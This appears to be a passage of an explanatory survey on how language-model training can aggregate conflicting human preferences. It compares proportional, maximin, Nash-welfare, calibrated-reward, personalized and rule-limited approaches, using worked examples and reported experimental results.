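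In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the most proportional version of the method gave every film at least 49% of its fair share, while RLHF and NLHF gave at least one group's favourite nothing. The proportional policy was less popular, winning 60% of comparisons against a randomly chosen film, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for NLHF. A softened version, which shifts probability towards responses with higher u, lets developers choose a point in between. It can't satisfy both proportionality and the principle of following a Condorcet winner, because following one means giving every other group's favourite a probability of zero.

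Results with language models were mixed. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about favourite colours, using simulated voters. The most proportional version gave the worst-served group only 9% of its fair share, but DPO gave it almost nothing. On a dataset of general instructions, α rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for groups that differed over style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for groups that differed over expertise. GPT-4.1 chose between the responses in this test. It also judged which group each response suited, which added noise.

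The method's policy depends on group size but not on intensity, so it is the same in the running example and its twin. The method also doesn't direct B to the people who want it, so each of the forty would still get A 60% of the time. Proportional chance treats the groups more evenly, but a randomly chosen user would receive their preferred response with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, compared with 60% if the model always produced A.

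### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep disagreement by training a small set of reward models, each with a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer one response equals the share of people who prefer it. Training minimizes the average of

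(weight of the models preferring y − share of people preferring y)².

In the running example, a model that ranks A higher, weighted 0.6, and a model that ranks B higher, weighted 0.4, together have no error. A single reward model has to rank one response higher, so its error is at least 0.4², or 0.16.

With this method, developers don't have to identify groups or track annotators, but they need several judgments of each pair to estimate the split. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general (unless P = NP), so Halpern and colleagues build an approximate one. They train the first model on the observed percentages, train each later model on the errors that remain, and then readjust all the weights.

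They tested this on four datasets with an average of 3.5 to 10 judgments per pair, though in one dataset the judgments came from reward models instead of people. Sets of two to four models often had lower error than any single reward model could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six. The models also ranked new responses differently, so they were not near-copies of one another.

Calibration doesn't show that the models correspond to real groups. A set of models calibrated on two 50–50 questions may wrongly imply that the same people form a bloc on both. Calibration also can't show that one model's supporters care more than another's, because it uses only how each model ranks the responses.

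Developers can train a separate policy on each reward model and use the policies in three ways:

- Show the user several answers, or combine them into one.
- Choose the policy that best matches a preference the user has stated.
- Pick a policy at random according to its weight.

In the running example, random choice produces A 60% of the time. Matching users to policies gives everyone their preferred response. Showing both answers lets people choose, but the forty would still have to read the joke they find degrading.

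A reward model that represents an extreme view could produce a policy that most people would strongly reject. Halpern and colleagues therefore measure how often each reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen person, and prove that developers can remove the worst outliers without losing much calibration. The guarantee is strongest when people mostly agree. If the most representative reward model disagrees with a quarter of people's choices, one that disagreed four times as often would have to disagree with every choice, which leaves few models that can count as outliers. Persistent and fanatical minorities also get similar scores, because both often disagree with everyone else, so removing outliers could exclude the people the method is meant to include.

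### Raising the worst-off group

A maximin target maximizes the utility of whichever group is worst off. In the running example, if the model produces A with probability p, the sixty have an expected utility of 0.9 + 0.1p and the forty have 1 − 0.9p. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 0.1, where everyone has an expected utility of 0.91. In the twin, the same calculation gives p = 0.9. Group sizes don't enter the calculation, so the results would be the same with ninety-nine people on one side and one on the other.

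Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply this idea to language models. If developers don't know the groups, an algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups settle. The policy then maximizes

the minimum over groups of (the group's average reward) − λ × KL(policy, reference policy).

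At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the policy in that group's favour.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% for short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while maximin training produced reviews that were positive and short. These two preferences are easy to combine, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when satisfying one group means disappointing the other.

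Larger tests used a 7-billion-parameter model and annotators simulated by GPT-4. A single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices less accurately as that group's share of the data fell.

| Larger group to smaller group | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

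In three datasets, ordinary RLHF gave one group of annotators a win rate of 52% to 54% against the original model when the two groups were equal in size, and 45% to 46% when the other group was ten times larger. Maximin training gave the same group 56% to 60%, with little or no loss for the other group. The maximin runs started from groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with the 52% to 54%. Each win rate came from the same 50 prompts, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

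The method works less well for small minorities. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. With less data, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate, so training raised a score that didn't match the minority's preferences. Their alternative learns shared traits from everyone's labels, then uses each group's labels only to learn how much weight that group gives each trait. This improved win rates by up to 20% over the original method. But if only a small group cares about a trait, other people's labels provide little information about it.

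*MPO* (2025) shows that maximin is the same as maximizing a weighted sum of the groups' rewards under the least favourable choice of weights. It combines different preferences in a post-processing step because earlier methods have practical limitations.

A deeper problem is that maximin depends on whose reward score is lowest, but comparisons don't determine where a score's zero is. In the running example, each group's favourite happens to have a utility of 1. The table keeps the utility differences the same and changes only the zero point.

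| Convention for each group's scores | Chance of A, running example |
|---|---|
| The favourite scores 0 | 10% |
| The two responses average 0 | 50% |
| The less-liked response scores 0 | 90% |

A developer who fits separate reward models to each group's comparisons can therefore turn a policy that protects the forty into one that favours the sixty by changing where each model's zero is set, which is an arbitrary convention. Choosing a non-arbitrary zero requires a judgment about when the two groups are equally well off, and comparisons can't provide that.

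The choice of groups matters just as much. Suppose 99 people value A at 1 and B at 0.5, while one person values A at 0 and B at 1. If that person counts as a group, maximin produces A only a third of the time, and total welfare falls from 99 to about 67. If the developer instead puts the person in a group with 49 others, maximin always produces A, because the group's average utility for A is 0.98. Maximin can therefore give one person with an extreme view great influence over the result, or fail to protect a badly affected person whose group is satisfied on average. In the earlier example of a respectful answer about a religion, maximin would remove the respectful tone 90% of the time because forty people hated the religion's followers.

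### Multiplying utilities

One possible training target is the product of everyone's utilities, which Halpern and colleagues call Nash welfare in their 2026 survey. The product falls sharply if anyone's utility approaches zero, so maximizing it gives extra weight to people who are badly off without ignoring everyone else. Nash welfare is different from the Nash equilibrium in NLHF.

Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, turn it into a voting method called the Nash Lottery. Voters give every option a rating of zero or more, and the method chooses the probabilities that maximize

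the sum over voters of log(the voter's expected rating).

Adding the logarithms of the expected ratings is equivalent to multiplying the ratings. If people in the running example report their utilities honestly, the lottery always picks B. Shifting a little probability from B to A would raise the logarithm for each of the sixty at a rate of 0.1/0.9 and lower it for each of the forty at a rate of 0.9, so the forty's combined loss would be more than five times the sixty's combined gain.

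The Nash Lottery also lets groups combine their influence behind a compromise. Suppose factions of 55, 25 and 20 people each have a favourite that the others dislike, but the two larger factions like a fourth option almost as much as their own favourites. The lottery gives this compromise a probability of 80% and the smallest faction's favourite 20%. Under most other methods, strategic voters in the largest faction could impose their own favourite.

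Voters can still exaggerate under the Nash Lottery. If the sixty rate B at zero, A's probability rises from 0 to 67%. If the forty respond by rating A at zero, it falls to 60%. B therefore keeps a 40% chance, whereas exaggeration on both sides made A certain to win under score voting, but the result again ignores intensity. This can happen without dishonesty if the developer sets each person's less-liked response to zero. Maximizing the product of utilities then gives A a 60% probability in both the running example and its twin, so this target reflects intensity only when the zero points are meaningful.

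Heitzig and Simmons compared voting methods in more than 2.5 million simulated group decisions. They measured satisfaction on a scale where each person's least-liked option scores 0 and their favourite scores 100. Average satisfaction was about 67 for plurality, approval and score voting, 61 for the Nash Lottery and a Condorcet method, and 57 for choosing a random voter's favourite. The Nash Lottery gave its most likely option an average probability of only about 53%, so its results depended heavily on chance.

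The other method, MaxParC, lets people support a compromise on condition that enough others do too, and relies less on chance. In more than three-quarters of the simulations, switching from score voting to MaxParC lowered average utility by at most one-seventh of the gap between the average and the worst-off voter under score voting. Whether that makes the switch worthwhile depends on how much weight the worst-off deserve. Most simulated voters preferred the results of the majority-based methods.

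### Different answers for different people

In the running example, we have to choose between the sixty and the forty only because everyone receives the same answer. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that models should learn what each user prefers instead of serving an average user who may not exist. A model could then include the joke for the sixty and leave it out for the forty, without anyone needing to know how much either group cares.

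Developers can personalize a model by storing a numerical summary of a user's preferences, training a small add-on to the model for each user, sending requests to different specialist modules, or placing notes about the user in the prompt. Gârbacea cites a benchmark on which personalized models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones.

A model can also adapt to groups. GLHF, a method from Brodkey and colleagues, keeps a separate policy for each named group. Someone who belongs to several groups receives a weighted mixture of those groups' policies, and each comparison updates the policy of every group the annotator belongs to. With enough comparisons, each group gets the same worst-case guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite that the policy is free to choose, the group's distortion approaches 1, even though GLHF never measures preference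 intensity.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The distortion for the worst-served group in each run averaged 1.08 for GLHF, 1.28 for NLHF and 1.12 for choosing a coffee uniformly at random. Random choice did better than NLHF because NLHF raised the population's average at the expense of several groups. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played different personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for NLHF and 1.74 for random choice. Random choice did much worse than in the coffee test because it often selected one of two incorrect explanations.

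GLHF has no information about a minority that the developer didn't name, and the annotation data described earlier suggest that someone's background is only a modest guide to their preferences. Learning from individuals avoids crude assumptions about groups but requires more personal data. To avoid telling the joke to the forty people, the model may need to record something sensitive about them. Gârbacea warns that even preferences about style can reveal someone's health or politics. New and anonymous users have no history to learn from, so the model still needs a default answer for them.

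Gârbacea also discusses the danger that a personalized model will confirm what users already believe, or use what it has learned about them to manipulate them. Giving each user different answers could also make it harder to hold a developer accountable. Gârbacea replies that developers can vary style while keeping facts and safety rules the same, and that a shared model has risks too. One study Gârbacea cites in support found a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions after people had used language models extensively. The study shows that a single model can narrow opinion, but it doesn't show that training on pooled preferences was the cause.

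Personalization is least controversial when an answer affects only the person who asked for it. In the earlier contraception example, the ten people who wanted frank answers would get them, and the disapproval of the other ninety wouldn't count. That follows Dworkin's advice to disregard preferences about other people's lives, and the developer doesn't have to identify those preferences. But personalization would also reveal a private home address to a curious user, because the person who lives there isn't part of the conversation. And it would give people who hate a religion the hostile answers they want, even if they then used those answers against its followers.

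### Limits that no vote can change

A fixed limit rules out certain responses, and the developer then maximizes the chosen target over the remaining ones, so no amount of support can bring a prohibited response back. Heitzig and Simmons similarly assume that voters choose only among options that respect basic rights and the law, and that a separate process decides which options those are.

In the running example, a rule against jokes that demean a group of people would remove A, so every target in the first table would select B. The developer would not need to know how many people objected or how strongly. The rule would still allow a harmless but slightly dull answer, even if ninety-nine people in a hundred disliked it.

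Gârbacea proposes a practical division:

- Models can adapt tone, length, format and technical level to each user.
- Value-laden or sensitive subjects need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the model has learned about them.
- Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties should be the same for everyone.

Some cases are hard to classify because a user's preferred tone can demean somebody else, and a safety rule can keep someone from getting medical information they need. In their work on calibrated rewards, Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues. They also warn that refusing too often makes a model less useful and that apparently neutral wording can hide a bias.

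Fixed limits also move the problem of majority power to the writing of the rules. A majority could ban the frank contraception answers as easily as it could outvote the people who want them. Gârbacea suggests open deliberation and a way to challenge the rules, as in a legal system. Limits protect only against harms that the people writing them foresaw. A general rule in favour of accuracy might not have required the warning about grapefruit juice in the earlier example, since the shorter answer contained no false statement.

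### When everyone needs the same answer

A model sometimes has to give the same answer to people with different preferences, such as when it writes a public notice, replies in a group chat or answers someone it has no information about. Developers also need consistent rules about when a model should refuse a request.

Choosing between answers at random works poorly in many of these cases. Suppose 5% of annotators prefer an answer that recommends a dangerously high dose of a painkiller, because it sounds more confident. If a million people ask the question, a proportional policy gives the dangerous answer to about 50,000 of them, while a policy that always follows the majority gives it to nobody. Even when no answer is dangerous, a user who asks twice may get contradictory replies.

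Heitzig and Simmons defend lotteries mainly for repeated, everyday decisions, where wins and losses can even out. They note that few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should rule the household, but that tossing a coin over each small decision would be better. A language model makes millions of small decisions, which supports using lotteries for matters such as style. But someone who receives one bad medical answer may not get a later win to make up for it.

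A majority target has advantages when there must be one answer. It requires only people's choices, so nobody has to define groups or decide where each person's utility scale begins. With two options, no one can gain by misreporting a preference. More people get the response they prefer than under a proportional lottery. NLHF also has the best worst-case guarantee possible with one comparison per person, although richer data could allow a better one.

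Kim and colleagues object that majority rule is unstable when opinion is almost evenly divided, because a tiny change in the votes can switch the policy completely.

The case for following the majority is stronger when the vote is lopsided, because the majority's choice can then lower average utility only slightly. But a small drop in the average could still mean that one person loses all of their well-being, and preventing that would require a fixed limit or a separate answer for that person.
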